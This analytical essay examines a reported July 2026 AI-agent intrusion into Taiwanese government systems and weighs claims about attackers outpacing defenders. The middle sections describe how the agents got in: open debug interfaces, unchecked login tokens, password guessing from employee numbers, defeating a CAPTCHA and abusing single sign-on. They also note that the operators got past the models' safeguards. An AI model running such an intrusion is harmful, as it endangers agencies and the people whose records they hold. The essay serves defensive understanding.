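# The Offense-Defense Balance in Cybersecurity After the 2026 AI Attack on Taiwan

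## The July 2026 attack and the question it raised

The offense-defense balance in cybersecurity compares the money, skilled labor and time attackers need to succeed with what defenders need to stop them. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations*, an article on how AI affects competition between states, defines the balance by the relative ease, speed and cost of attack. If attacks come to require fewer resources while defense requires as much as before, a network that was adequately protected last year may not be this year, even though nothing in the network has changed.

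In July 2026, hackers used AI software to break into government systems in Taiwan over four days, and many commentators took the case as evidence that the balance had moved toward attackers. *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, in the trade publication CyberScoop, presented it as the first publicly known autonomous AI hack of a government. Most of the technical detail comes from Dream, an Israeli company that sells AI security to governments and so benefits commercially if the case looks alarming. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has confirmed that an attack took place but has confirmed much less about what the attackers obtained.

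### The software

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal. Where a chatbot can answer a question about a website, an agent can open the site, read its code, try a password, read the error message and try something else. The software that gives a model its tools, memory and task planning is called an agent framework. The attackers used two, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, both open source and free to download. it-daily's *Autonomous AI agent frameworks evolve rapidly* describes them as layers around language models such as Anthropic's Claude, built to keep their memory and continue long tasks, whereas earlier assistants lost the context once the user closed the application.

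Many people use these frameworks for everyday chores, and neither is a hacking tool. On March 25, months before the attack, Taiwan's Administration for Cyber Security, part of the digital ministry, warned about OpenClaw in a press release, *小心AI代理變資安破口 資安署提醒導入OpenClaw應落實五項資安防護* (數位發展部資安署, 2026). It said that such agents hold very high system privileges and run around the clock, so a poorly protected one could let hackers into its owner's computer and company network. The agency was concerned about the risk to people who install OpenClaw, but the July attackers had installed it to attack others.

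### From the first wave to the public statement

The attack ran from July 1 to July 4, in 12 waves. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* both give these dates, which trace back to Dream's research. On July 20, Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security began issuing alerts while the government investigated. The Financial Times and Dream both published on August 12. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the ministry would not confirm any specifics that day and said only that agencies follow established procedures when incidents occur. The ministry issued a fuller statement on August 13.

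The alerts began on July 20, according to the fullest English account of the ministry's statement, Blanchard and Satter's (2026) Reuters report *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*. The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days* also gives that date for the alerts. The ministry dated the detection itself only to "July". Some press reports wrongly say the attack started on July 20, including HSToday's *Taiwan Government Says It Was Hit by ‘Abnormal’ AI-Assisted Cyberattack*, which reprints the opening of a Guardian article and describes an attack that "began on 20 July".

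Taiwan issued its first alert 19 days after the first wave and 16 days after the attackers had finished their twelfth. Misreading the date matters because it makes it seem that Taiwan warned its agencies on the day the attack started.

Those 19 days are an upper limit on the detection delay, the time from an attacker's first action until the defender recognizes that an intrusion is under way. The actual delay could have been shorter, because government monitors may have noticed something well before the institute sent its first alert.

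### Dream's archive and the numbers in it

Dream reconstructed the attack from the attackers' own files. CyberScoop reported that the company found them online in an archive of about 160 megabytes, and Paganini puts the count at 1,395 files. Dream describes the archive as the agents' "complete operational workspace", and all the widely repeated figures come from it. The software ran up to eight agents at once. They mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and copied about 2,564 personnel records, which Blanchard and Satter place in Taiwan's justice ministry. The accounts were valuable because of single sign-on, a shared login service that gives one account access to many connected systems, so a password the agents guessed for one system also worked on others.

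Press reports got two of these findings wrong. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reported the eight agents as eight AI models, but several agents can run on one model, and the number describes how many lines of work the software pursued in parallel. The second error overstates the attack. Several outlets wrote that the operation went on to "hit" Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, and Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, wrote that it "moved into" them. Dream, as quoted by CyberScoop, said the software was "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses, along with government IT suppliers and a government email system. Scanning means looking for a way in. It is hostile, and worrying at a nuclear regulator, but it is not a breach, and the quoted passage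 reports no theft from any of these organizations.

The archive of files from the attackers' side is unusually direct evidence of what the agents tried, in what order, and what they recorded as a success, but agents make mistakes about their own results. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports Dream's finding that the software flagged and discarded seven false positives during the campaign, including a supposed database flaw that was actually an email server timing out. This is some reassurance that the software checked its work, but the count of successes still originated in its own records. Server logs from the affected agencies, which the Taiwanese government is in a position to hold, could settle how accurate those records are. Dream declined to share its data when Reuters asked.

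### What Taiwan confirmed

Dream said only that the victim was a government in Asia, citing company policy. The Financial Times identified it as Taiwan, citing a person familiar with the matter. The stolen data supported this because it was in traditional Chinese, the script that government systems in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use. The ministry's statement a day later left no real doubt that Taiwan had suffered an attack of this kind.

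The ministry said that it had fully investigated the sources, methods and scope of the attack, and that the affected agencies had completed their "handling" of it. That term leaves open when the agencies contained the intrusion, meaning when they stopped it from spreading by steps such as locking accounts, ending sessions or isolating systems. They could truthfully have reported in August that their handling was complete whether they had locked the 85 accounts on July 2 or July 25. According to SecureWorld, the ministry also said that the attackers used backup and test systems as stepping stones.

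The ministry's monthly security bulletin for July, 數位發展部's *資通安全網路月報* (2026), has had far less attention than the official statement of August 13. It reports that hackers used OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and other open-source agents against government websites. It also reports that they broke into a cloud service and that data leaked as a result. The August 13 statement, as Reuters and CNN quoted it, names only OpenClaw and does not mention any loss of data. On both points, the bulletin brings the official account closer to Dream's.

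| | Dream | Ministry of Digital Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | A government in Asia | Taiwanese government agencies |
| Timing | July 1 to 4 | Detected in July; alerts from July 20 |
| Tools | Hermes Agent and OpenClaw | OpenClaw in the statement; both in the bulletin |
| Role of people | "Near-autonomous" | Manual work combined with AI agents |
| Damage | 85 accounts, about 2,564 personnel records | A cloud breach that leaked data; no counts |
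| Origin | A Chinese-language operator | Overseas; no country |

Neither the statement as the press quoted it nor the bulletin contains Dream's figures. Readers could easily think the ministry had confirmed them, because the first key takeaway in Tenable's analysis describes the ministry as confirming an attack that mapped 21 systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 records. The figures may well be right, but so far Dream is the only source for them.

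The two accounts may not fully overlap. The ministry's bulletin lists weaknesses that attackers exploited on individual sites, including SQL injection (inserting database commands into a web request) and path traversal (getting files from outside a site's public folders). In Dream's account, the agents got in mainly through guessed passwords and login flaws. The ministry could be describing a wider set of attacks than the archive covers, or the same attack as its victims recorded it. Because the tools, target and month match, the two accounts very likely describe the same campaign, at least in large part, but this is an inference.

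The two sides also disagree about who noticed first. The ministry said that its own cybersecurity monitoring units detected the attack in July. The Financial Times, excerpted in OODA Loop's *China-linked hackers hit Taiwan in unprecedented ‘autonomous’ AI cyber attack*, credited Dream as the company that "first identified the intrusion", and an editorial in the Taipei Times (2026) repeated the claim. Each side has a reason to prefer its own version, since the ministry is responsible for the security of those networks and Dream sells cybersecurity. Both accounts could be true. Government monitors may have seen strange traffic and odd logins while Dream found the archive that revealed the whole campaign. A date for Dream's discovery would help, but neither Reuters nor CyberScoop gives one. The alerts of July 20 show that the government knew something was wrong more than three weeks before Dream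 published, but not whether it found out unaided.

### Who was behind it

Suspicion immediately fell on China. The main evidence is that the operators' internal communications were in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Tenable adds that the order of targets, from a government portal to the nuclear safety agency to energy companies, fits what Chinese intelligence has sought in Taiwan before. Chinese cyberattacks on Taiwan were already common, with Taiwan's National Security Bureau counting an average of 2.63 million a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025, up 6 percent from 2024.

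This evidence is decent but only circumstantial. People outside mainland China also write simplified Chinese, and anyone can plant it. The use of agents weakens the clue a little further, because Dream found the simplified script in internal status reports. If the software wrote those reports, their language reflects the model and its instructions as well as the operator. A long record of Chinese attacks makes China the most likely suspect, but it would also make China a natural choice for someone trying to frame another country.

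Even a confident link to China would not show who ordered the attack. Dream described a "Chinese-language operator" but did not attribute the attack to a specific actor or group, according to OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack*. Experts CNN consulted for Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* thought a Chinese connection highly probable but would not say whether the instigator was public or private. Tenable considered a state operation, a contractor close to the state and a false flag. It judged a contractor or a patriotic hacker most likely, with the state a close second. It also noted that the attribution depends entirely on Dream, because no other company had corroborated a link to a Chinese state body. The ministry's statement left China out altogether, and Reuters got no immediate reply when it asked Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office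 for comment.

Uncertainty about who carried out the July attack matters for the offense-defense balance as well as for diplomacy. If it was a well-funded state service, it did what capable adversaries have long done, with newer tools. If a freelancer managed it with free software, more people can now attack a government.

### Two questions

Dream concluded from the case, Liu reports, that the cost of running a competent attack "has collapsed" while the cost of defending against one has not. The ministry also described attacks that AI had made faster, cheaper and larger in scale. These statements raise the question of whether attack is gaining on defense. One successful intrusion cannot answer it, particularly when the coverage of Dream's claim gives no cost for either the attack or the defense. The ministry's bulletin counts 145 security incident reports from government bodies in July, about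 38% fewer than in July 2025, and 62 of the 145 came from drills. But a four-day sweep through 21 systems counts no more in that total than a trivial break-in, so the fall is poor evidence that defenders are winning.

The other question is what governments must change. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, told CNN that every country is still unprepared, in law and policy as well as in technology. Taiwan's government gave an early answer by the end of August in a national alert, which the university STUST reposted as *【資安訊息】因應前沿AI資安威脅及資安事件,請各機關採取應對措施* (2026). The alert instructs all agencies to shut down idle websites, to remove from the public internet any test and backup systems that should not be exposed there, and to isolate or schedule replacements for old equipment that can no longer receive security updates. These orders are sensible, and the second deals directly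 with the stepping stones that the ministry described. But agencies have one month to comply, much longer than the four days the attackers needed.

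## How the intrusion worked and how much the AI decided

The agents got in through ordinary weaknesses. Lagonsin lists developer interfaces left open on live systems, passwords derived from employee numbers, and a login bridge that didn't require a second proof of identity. None was a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers use before its maker has a fix. Tenable adds that no single catalogued vulnerability explains the campaign, so an agency that had installed every available update could still have lost data.

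Each stage should also have left some trace. No affected agency has published its server logs, so those traces have to be inferred from what web servers and login services normally record.

### From one portal to 85 accounts

The agents started from a single government web portal. Modern websites send part of their code to every visitor's browser, and in this portal's code the agents found the addresses of interfaces behind the site and the settings of the national single sign-on service. According to SecureWorld, the settings revealed six separate login domains, every login method the service supported and its signing keys. Such services normally publish only the public half of a key, which lets other systems check a login but does not let anyone forge one. The agents then mapped 21 connected systems, meaning they learned that each system existed and how it connected to the others. The figure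 is not a count of breached systems.

This first weakness is hardly a flaw, because connected websites have to publish some of this information for shared login to work. A defender had little chance of recognizing an attack at this point, since the agents' requests would have looked much like a visitor's, apart from their number and pace. Tenable also warns that agent traffic closely resembles legitimate security testing.

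One address in the portal's code led to a public documentation site that showed developers how to connect their software to the national sign-on. Dream called the choice to follow that address fully autonomous. Of all the steps, this one looks most like the work of a skilled hacker, but it gained the attackers nothing confirmed. The agents copied the guide, downloaded two sample projects and ran an automated review of the code, which found no confirmed way in. They noticed that a malicious web page might be able to trick a logged-in user's browser into sending the portal unwanted requests, but this played no part in the confirmed breaches. Those came from server flaws that, in Tenable's summary of Dream's findings, a standard test from outside could have found, so a routine security test in June might have exposed them. Government monitors probably could not see the agents' activity on the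 documentation site, because it sat on a commercial hosting platform, which would hold the download records.

The agents had more success with interfaces that did not check who was sending a request. Some were debugging interfaces, which developers use for testing and should remove before a site goes live. These gave a valid logged-in session to anyone who sent a request. Another interface accepted login tokens, the digital passes that a sign-on service issues, without verifying the signature that proves them genuine. Yet another exposed the staff directory. Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, told the trade publication SC Media that it gave out names, departments, usernames and national sign-on identifiers without requiring a login.

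These openings should have left clearer traces, because a session that starts without a login is abnormal, and so is an outside address requesting an entire staff list. But the owners would notice these requests only if they recorded and read them, and they are unlikely to monitor an interface they forgot to remove.

With a directory of valid accounts, the agents could start guessing passwords. At least 85 employees had passwords that followed a predictable pattern based on their employee number. The login page had a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors, but the agents solved it with character-recognition software. This stage of the intrusion probably left the most visible traces, with many failed logins across many accounts in a short time. A rule that locks an account after several wrong passwords can miss such an attack, because each account may have only a few failures.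 SecureWorld and Vectra AI's *Five AI attacks the same three blind spots* both report the 85 successes but not how many accounts the agents tried, so it is unclear how common bad passwords were among staff.

### What the accounts opened

Of the 85 accounts, 84 passed through the single sign-on bridge without a further check because internal systems relied on the portal's authentication. It is less clear how many internal systems the accounts reached, and access to many would be a much more serious problem than access to one. SecureWorld describes the agents testing the accounts against every internal system that trusted the bridge, while Vectra AI describes the 84 accounts entering "an internal system".

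Each of these logins used a correct password and would have looked legitimate by itself, but it would have looked stranger for dozens of employee accounts to log in to internal systems in quick succession, perhaps from the same few addresses.

The agents then copied the personnel records, a full export of a user database and details of the internal network. They also took passwords for internal databases and the secrets that applications use to identify themselves to the sign-on service. Lagonsin reports that they also set up persistent access, a way to return later, on a government web application. The credentials and the persistent access may be worth more to an attacker than the personnel records. If an agency had reset only the 85 passwords, the intruder would still have had a way back in and working credentials for its databases.

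Defenders would expect to see large outgoing transfers and unexplained changes to the web application at this stage. Better passwords alone might not have prevented the theft, because SecureWorld says the data left by a combination of routes, including interfaces that required no login. It does not say how many records left by each route.

### Were the nuclear agency and energy companies breached?

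The best evidence still suggests that the agents only scanned the nuclear safety agency, the energy companies, the IT suppliers and the government email system. Dream's post, as quoted by CyberScoop, says the agents were looking for configuration errors, exposed administration pages and exploitable flaws. SecureWorld also describes scanning.

Other accounts use verbs that suggest more than scanning. The Financial Times, in an excerpt carried by OODA Loop, describes the tool as "expanding the attack to" the nuclear agency and energy companies. CNN's report, republished by the American broadcaster KEYT, says the attack "extended to" them, and Tenable says the operation expanded to "reach" them. CPO Magazine goes furthest, presenting the nuclear agency, energy companies and IT vendors as the apparent victims of the whole campaign. Dream's own wording probably explains some of this, because its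 sentence first says that the attacker "expanded the operation" to these organizations and only then says that the expansion consisted of scanning. A writer who kept only the first half would describe something close to a breach.

None of these accounts identifies any password, record or system that the attackers took from the wider targets. The AI Incident Database lists Taiwan's justice ministry among the bodies allegedly harmed but leaves out the nuclear agency and the energy companies. Ynet's *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026) names both the justice ministry and the nuclear agency as targets, which is correct whether or not the agents got into the nuclear agency. Dream's commercial interest also makes its description of a scan more credible, because the company would have little reason to play down a break-in at a nuclear regulator.

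A scan can still give an attacker a list of weak points to use later. It usually shows up as a burst of requests for pages that may not exist. Each organization would have seen only its own share of the requests, and would have needed to exchange information with the others to learn that somebody was searching the whole sector.

### How the system coordinated its agents

In each wave of the attack, every agent had its own target or technique. Vectra AI reports that the system continuously updated a ranking of 14 attack chains, which are sequences of steps leading from an opening to something worth stealing.

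SecureWorld describes the ranking as a scoring method with two layers. The first layer rated how much confidence each finding deserved. A positive result from a scanning tool counted as evidence, and so did a manual confirmation. The second layer scored whole chains, by multiplying the share of steps already confirmed by an estimate concerning obstacles that would stop the chain altogether. SecureWorld gives that estimate as the probability of such an obstacle, but then the likeliest failures would score highest, so the system presumably used the probability of avoiding one:

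score = (confirmed steps ÷ all steps) × (1 − probability of a fatal obstacle)

An example with invented numbers shows how this would make the system change course. Suppose one chain has three of its four steps confirmed and a 20% chance of a fatal obstacle, so it scores 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.60. A second chain has two of four steps confirmed and a 10% chance of a fatal obstacle, so it scores 0.45, and the agents work on the first. If they then hit a login check they cannot pass, the estimated chance of a fatal obstacle might rise to 90%. The first chain's score would drop to about 0.08, and the agents would move to the second without a person having to notice the failure or redirect the work.

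Dream calls the method Bayesian, meaning that estimates change as evidence arrives. The formula for chains is closer to a rule of thumb, because the share of steps confirmed is not a probability, and a chain with three easy steps confirmed can still have an impossible fourth.

The system gave its best chain, from a guessed account into the internal systems, a 99% chance of success, and 84 of the 85 accounts (98.8%) then got through. SecureWorld treats this as validation of the method, but it is weaker evidence than the close match suggests. Under the formula above, a short chain can score 99% only if the agents have already confirmed every step, so most of the uncertainty was gone before the system made its forecast. The 85 accounts were also not separate tests, because they all used the same route, and once one had got through, the others were likely to follow.

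The system also ran sessions labeled "Learning Cycles" in its logs. The agents searched vulnerability databases, the code-sharing site GitHub and security publications for techniques suited to the target's software, then used the results in the next wave. Tenable considers this real adaptation rather than a script with branches written in advance. That may well be right, but neither Tenable nor SecureWorld ties a successful entry to a technique the agents learned this way. The entries they describe relied on open interfaces, unchecked tokens and weak passwords, which any competent tester would have tried early.

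The system also used separate agents to retest each finding. SecureWorld reports that a finding counted as confirmed only after six rounds of verification, which were labeled "independent" in the logs. They may not have been fully independent, since agents that run on the same model can share blind spots. Still, the checks caught seven false findings, and other attackers have done worse. *Chinese-Speaking Hackers Use Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek AI Agents* (Kathir, 2026) describes a separate campaign across Asia that the security company Hunt.io uncovered. In that campaign, an agent system called SecFlow accepted a false report of a software flaw and used it in more than 27 follow-up tests, all of which failed. Agents can build on a mistake as readily as on a real discovery, and how well they check their findings depends heavily on the people who build the system.

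### Does the ministry's report describe the same events?

The July bulletin from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部) reports a cloud breach and the exploitation of website flaws, but it doesn't give exact dates or name any agencies.

This only partly fits Dream's account. Data leaked in both, but the bulletin does not mention guessed passwords or the single sign-on bridge in connection with the agents, and these are central to Dream's version. SQL injection fits particularly badly. The ministry lists it among the website flaws that attackers exploited, but the one that the agents suspected in Dream's account was a false alarm from the email server. The agents may have found a working one elsewhere, or the ministry may be counting other attacks.

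Other attacks were possible. Kathir lists the Kuomintang Party History Archives in Taiwan among the targets of the SecFlow campaign, and cites another Hunt.io assessment of an actor who mainly targeted Taiwanese and Indonesian government systems. The use of Hermes Agent does not identify an attacker either. Tenable notes that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the tool was also used by a Chinese-speaking individual who had no known connection to the Taiwan operation.

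The bulletin also describes a website that revealed its own password-reset codes, which let an attacker take over an administrator's account. The ministry presents this as a separate incident and does not link it to AI, although the flaw resembles the login flaws in Dream's report.

So the bulletin probably covers the campaign that Dream found, but it may also cover others. The two accounts may not be independent. Lagonsin reports that Dream notified the affected government bodies through national emergency response channels, but doesn't say when. If the notice arrived before the ministry finished its investigation, the ministry could have learned the names of the tools from Dream.

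### Fully autonomous or near-autonomous

Paganini wrote that the case looked like the first "fully autonomous, end-to-end" AI hacking operation against a government, and SecureWorld's headline also uses "fully autonomous". CNN stressed that the system decided what to do next without human intervention. Dream preferred "near-autonomous", meaning that people choose the target and the goal and AI agents choose most of the steps. Tenable adopted that term too, and many of the security professionals SC Media consulted would not call the operation "fully autonomous".

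The dispute over whether the attack was "fully autonomous" or "near-autonomous" is mostly about wording. Few people on either side claim that the software chose to attack Taiwan by itself, or deny that it ran much of the operation. The evidence is uneven on which parts the software carried out and which parts people did.

| Work | Who did it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the initial target and the goal | People | Surace in SC Media |
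| Building and tuning the system | People | Dream, quoted by CyberScoop |
| Mapping systems and guessing passwords | Agents | Tenable, from Dream's findings |
| Changing technique after a failure | Agents | Lagonsin, from Dream's findings |
| Adding the nuclear agency and energy companies | Unclear | Tenable credits the agents |
| Starting each of the 12 waves | Unclear | No direct account |

The operators also got past the safeguards of the underlying language models.

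It is uncertain how the wider targets were chosen. Tenable says the agents decided when to expand into new sectors, but it also treats the order of targets as a sign of Chinese intelligence priorities. If the agents picked the nuclear regulator because it looked reachable, that choice is weak evidence of what the operator wanted. A target list from the operator would be better evidence, but it would also mean the expansion was less autonomous than Tenable suggests.

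The ministry's statement may contradict Dream more directly, depending on how it is translated. Blanchard and Satter translate its description of the attack as a hybrid of "manual operations" and attacks assisted by AI agents, which implies that people were at keyboards during the intrusion. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* translates it as "conventional hacking" combined with AI agents. "Conventional hacking" could mean familiar techniques carried out by either people or AI, in which case the statement doesn't conflict with Dream.

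Neither Dream nor the ministry had a complete view. Dream worked from the agents' workspace, which would show in detail what the agents did but could easily contain no trace of a person working from another computer. The ministry could examine the servers under attack, but requests from people and agents can look identical there. Timing would help, because nobody carries out eight lines of attack at once by hand, but fast traffic can also come from ordinary scanning tools run by a person. Time-stamped records of every instruction the operators gave their agents would be much better evidence.

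The attacker used AI for work that would normally occupy several skilled people: reading website code, trying passwords on account after account, retesting findings and looking up new techniques. Amir Becker, Dream's chief business and strategy officer, told Lagonsin's publication that an operation like this once required a sophisticated team, a budget and months of work. Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, told SC Media that the number of skilled operators an adversary could assign to a target used to limit sophisticated attacks, but that one person can now potentially direct the equivalent of a team.

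That is a large saving, but more in carrying out the attack than in preparing it. Dream's own post says that building a system this capable takes more than running a model. Someone had to adapt it to the task, coordinate the agents and refine how it made decisions. Part of that work only has to be done once, since an operator can reuse the same scoring method and checks against another government. Part of it may have to be repeated for each new target, and the more that does, the more an attacker still depends on skilled people.

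## What commentators said about attackers outpacing defenders

Attackers have gained something if one person can direct agents that do the work of a team. Many commentators went further and concluded that attackers are now outpacing defenders. That conclusion combines the claims that AI makes attacks faster, that it makes them cheaper, and that defenders are losing. Each claim can be true without the others. A fast attack can be expensive if the agents use a lot of computing power, and a cheap attack can fail. Sending a million scam emails has cost almost nothing for decades, but filters stop most of them before anyone reads them.

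The commentators had much better evidence about speed than about cost or about who is winning.

### Attacks are faster

Liu reports that, according to Taiwan's digital ministry, the agents sped up the attacks by quickly combining hacking techniques and exploiting weaknesses in secondary systems. The ministry doesn't sell security products, but it has some reason to stress how novel the attack was.

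Tenable makes the most careful version of the claim. Its researchers call the use of agents "additive, not transformative". They compared the Taiwan operator with an individual in China known as knaithe, whom Unit 42 had investigated, and with JADEPUFFER, a database extortion operation. All three used AI agents to carry out the work, which was new, but their methods of gaining access, control servers and efforts to hide were ordinary. Tenable concludes that attackers still go through the same steps, but much faster.

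Tenable also gives a measured example of that speed, from the security company Sysdig's research on JADEPUFFER. When one step of the attack failed, the agent found the cause and sent a corrected version within 31 seconds. Few other commentators offered evidence from outside Dream's archive. But the 31 seconds cover only one correction, and a whole attack also includes dead ends and waiting.

Other claims about speed had less evidence behind them. Matt Hartman, chief strategy officer of the security firm Merlin Group, told SC Media that AI cuts reconnaissance from days to minutes, but didn't cite a measurement. The Next Web wrote that the attackers had raided a ministry in the time a human crew would need to "warm up". Neither had a timed attack on similar systems by a human team, which a fair comparison would need. Some of the speed may also have little to do with AI. An ordinary script can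 try passwords based on employee numbers across thousands of accounts, and criminals have used such scripts for years.

Tenable and the security company Trend Micro disagree about how the higher tempo affects defense. Security teams often describe an attack as a "kill chain", a series of stages from scouting the target to stealing its data, in which breaking any one stage stops the attack. Tenable says the kill chain has not fundamentally changed. Tom Kellermann, a vice president at Trend Micro's TrendAI, says that defense based on a linear kill chain no longer works against AI-driven attacks. AsiaAI.FYI's *Trend Micro's AI Cyber Warning* (2026), which summarizes a report by the Taiwanese outlet iThome, gives his reasons: attackers now use AI to change their methods during an attack, switch control servers quickly, and stay inside their targets long term, whereas they used to take data and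 leave.

The July attack partly supports each of them. The agents changed technique when something failed and left themselves a way back in, much as Kellermann describes. But 84 stolen accounts passed through the same single sign-on bridge, and requiring a second proof of identity there, the simplest kind of kill-chain defense, would probably have blocked all 84. It would not have protected the interfaces that required no login.

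### Attacks are cheaper

The best-known version of this claim is Dream's statement that the cost of a competent attack has collapsed while the cost of defense has not. Trey Ford, chief strategy and trust officer at the security company Bugcrowd, went a little further in SC Media, saying that the unit cost of a capable intrusion had "fallen off a cliff" and that the cost of defending an enterprise hadn't moved at all. He argues that free tools and AI have closed the skills gap, and that an agent never stops working or runs out of ideas when one path fails. He uses Dream's figures as his examples.

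Chris Lentricchia of Sweet Security similarly described a "democratization" of abilities that only sophisticated states used to have, and he expects a much broader group of attackers to get them. Hartman thought the economics mattered more than the autonomy, because the operators used publicly available frameworks where a state would once have built its own tools.

Harry Thomas of Frenos called the case "less a story about AI replacing hackers and more about AI multiplying them". This sounds close to Ford and Lentricchia's view, but it leads to a different prediction about who benefits. If AI multiplies skill, the groups that already employ good hackers gain the most, and each of them can attack many more targets. A government would then face more attacks from familiar adversaries, and fewer from complete beginners, than it would if AI replaced skill and let those beginners break in.

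The evidence so far fits Thomas's version somewhat better. Tenable says the barrier to entry has collapsed, and its main example is knaithe, who built comparable tools alone. But knaithe used the agents to scan for vulnerable software, and manually exploited the three Citrix network devices in the confirmed data thefts and the 11 other systems where knaithe ran commands. AI seems to have helped a capable hacker search faster, which doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same.

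None of these commentators said how much an attack or a defense costs. The ministry also called the attacks cheaper, but server logs do not show what an attacker spent. The claim is still plausible, because the frameworks are free and skilled labor is expensive.

The claim that defense costs have stayed the same is harder to accept. IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Is Empowering Cyberdefense* (2026), which introduces a report by Matthew Hutson, says that security teams at companies including Microsoft and CrowdStrike use AI agents to detect, isolate and patch threats in hours instead of days. Microsoft and CrowdStrike sell security products, so they also have reason to describe their agents favorably. But if the description is even roughly right, the cost of defense has changed for some organizations. Ford himself advises defenders to combine machine speed with human expertise,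 which would make little sense if AI helped only attackers.

### Defenders are losing

Few commentators said outright that defenders are losing. More often they described a worrying trend and left readers to draw that conclusion.

Kenny Huang came close to saying that attackers are outpacing defenders when he remarked that every country is still unprepared. He chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, the nonprofit that manages the .tw internet domain, so he has less to gain from alarm than a security vendor does. In Liu's report, he also says that AI, which once only assisted human hackers, has become the main player. He cites no evidence beyond the July attack. Countries may well be unprepared, but that doesn't show they are losing to attackers, since this kind of attack could still be rare.

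The Taipei Times editorial of August 21 says only that AI "could" significantly reduce the cost of attacks while defense becomes more difficult. It takes its account of the intrusion from Dream and the ministry, and adds no evidence. It also repeats a warning from Amir Becker of Dream that governments must now assume they face a permanent cyberattack. The editorial itself calls for stronger laws, better monitoring, several lines of defense, backup systems, and real-time sharing of intelligence on AI threats among friendly countries. It argues that cybersecurity can't be left to each party to handle alone, and the scans of the energy companies support that argument.

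The editorial says that Taiwan faced an average of 2.6 million "cyberbreaches" a day from China last year, but the figure comes from the National Security Bureau's count of attacks, nearly all of which must have failed. If they had all been breaches, there would have been about 30 successful break-ins every second, enough to show that attackers were outpacing defenders.

The Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research organization that does not sell security products, reports the same count over a longer period. The count was 1.23 million a day in 2023, and the 6 percent rise in 2025 implies about 2.48 million a day in 2024. It therefore roughly doubled in 2024 and then nearly leveled off. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent did not exist yet in 2024, so they did not cause the jump. The count also doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded, which is what matters for deciding who is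 winning.

The institute expects attacks like the one in July to become more frequent and complex, and says that Taiwan must significantly improve its cybersecurity. Its account uses the same figures as Dream's, but adds that the agents changed tactics when "blocked by the Taiwanese government". If true, this would suggest that defenders were responding during the four days. But Becker, in Liu's report, says only that the system adapts when "an approach gets blocked". A login check or a closed port can block an approach without anyone watching.

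Two other analyses from August contain less about the balance. In *Inside the AI Hack That Hunted Taiwan's Energy Vulnerabilities*, an episode of a War on the Rocks podcast, Webster and Wiley (2026) treat the search for weaknesses in Taiwan's energy systems as a primary aim of the attack. That would make sense for a state preparing for a conflict, if the operator rather than the agents chose those targets. For *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Tools To Target Taiwan* (Wang and LaMattina), the broadcaster TaiwanPlus interviewed Crystal Tu of the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a Taiwanese defense think tank, but the written version doesn't include her assessment. It reports that a ministry spokesperson would not discuss the breach itself but acknowledged that AI had transformed the nature of security incidents.

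Ford said that the Taiwan attack was not the first AI-driven attack on a government but "the first one we've heard about". If many such attacks go unnoticed, defenders are doing worse than the public record shows. Tenable says the incidents it tracks suggest that he is right. But Tenable does not say that either of the two other attackers it compares with the Taiwan operator broke into a government. Ford may still be right, because attackers who do not leave their files online are harder to catch.

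Tenable's forecasts are more useful here because they can be tested. In August it predicted that the same or similar frameworks would probably be used against targets outside Taiwan within three to six months. It also expected, with moderate confidence, that more groups would adopt the methods within six to 12 months. Both forecasts concern the number of attacks. Showing that defenders are losing would require evidence that a growing share of attacks succeed, or that damage is growing faster than the number of attempts.

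### Who added evidence, and who sells defenses

| Commentator | Position | Evidence beyond Dream's figures | Sells security products or services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | Attack costs collapsed, defense costs did not | Source of the figures; no costs | Yes |
| Ford, Bugcrowd | The same, in stronger terms | None | Yes |
| Lentricchia, Sweet Security | Many more attackers will gain these abilities | None | Yes |
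| Thomas, Frenos | AI multiplies hackers | None | Yes |
| Hartman, Merlin Group | Economics matter more than autonomy | None | Yes |
| Tenable | Familiar methods, higher tempo | Comparison with two other attackers | Yes |
| Ministry of Digital Affairs | Attacks are faster, cheaper and larger | Its own investigation, mostly unpublished | No |
| Huang, Taiwan Network Information Center | Every country is unprepared | None | No |
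| Taipei Times | Attack could get cheaper and defense harder | None | No |
| Institute for the Study of War | Attacks will grow in frequency and complexity | Government counts of attacks | No |

The vendors' advice tended to match their products. Thomas told SC Media that periodic security assessments are no longer enough and that defenders must continuously test the paths into their networks. Frenos sells software that does this for industrial networks. Ford said defenders need "irreplaceable human depth", because an agent can't know which systems matter most to a business or spot an odd misconfiguration as an experienced researcher can. Bugcrowd connects companies with human researchers who look for flaws. Chen Burshan, chief executive of Skyhawk Security, which sells simulated attacks, wants companies to test how such an attack would unfold in their own systems.

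SC Media quoted six executives from six security firms a day after the story broke. All of them were reacting to Dream's account, so their agreement is much closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Their advice may still be good, and people often join a security company because they already believe in its approach.

### Whether defenders can use the same tools

From September onward, some writers paid more attention to how AI could help defenders. *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense* (Fleischer, 2026), an opinion article for TechRadar, argues that AI "doesn't inherently favor the attacker" but that failing to act does. This contradicts the idea that the balance has permanently shifted toward attackers. Under this argument, the outcome depends on how quickly defenders adopt AI, and governments are often slow to adopt new technology.

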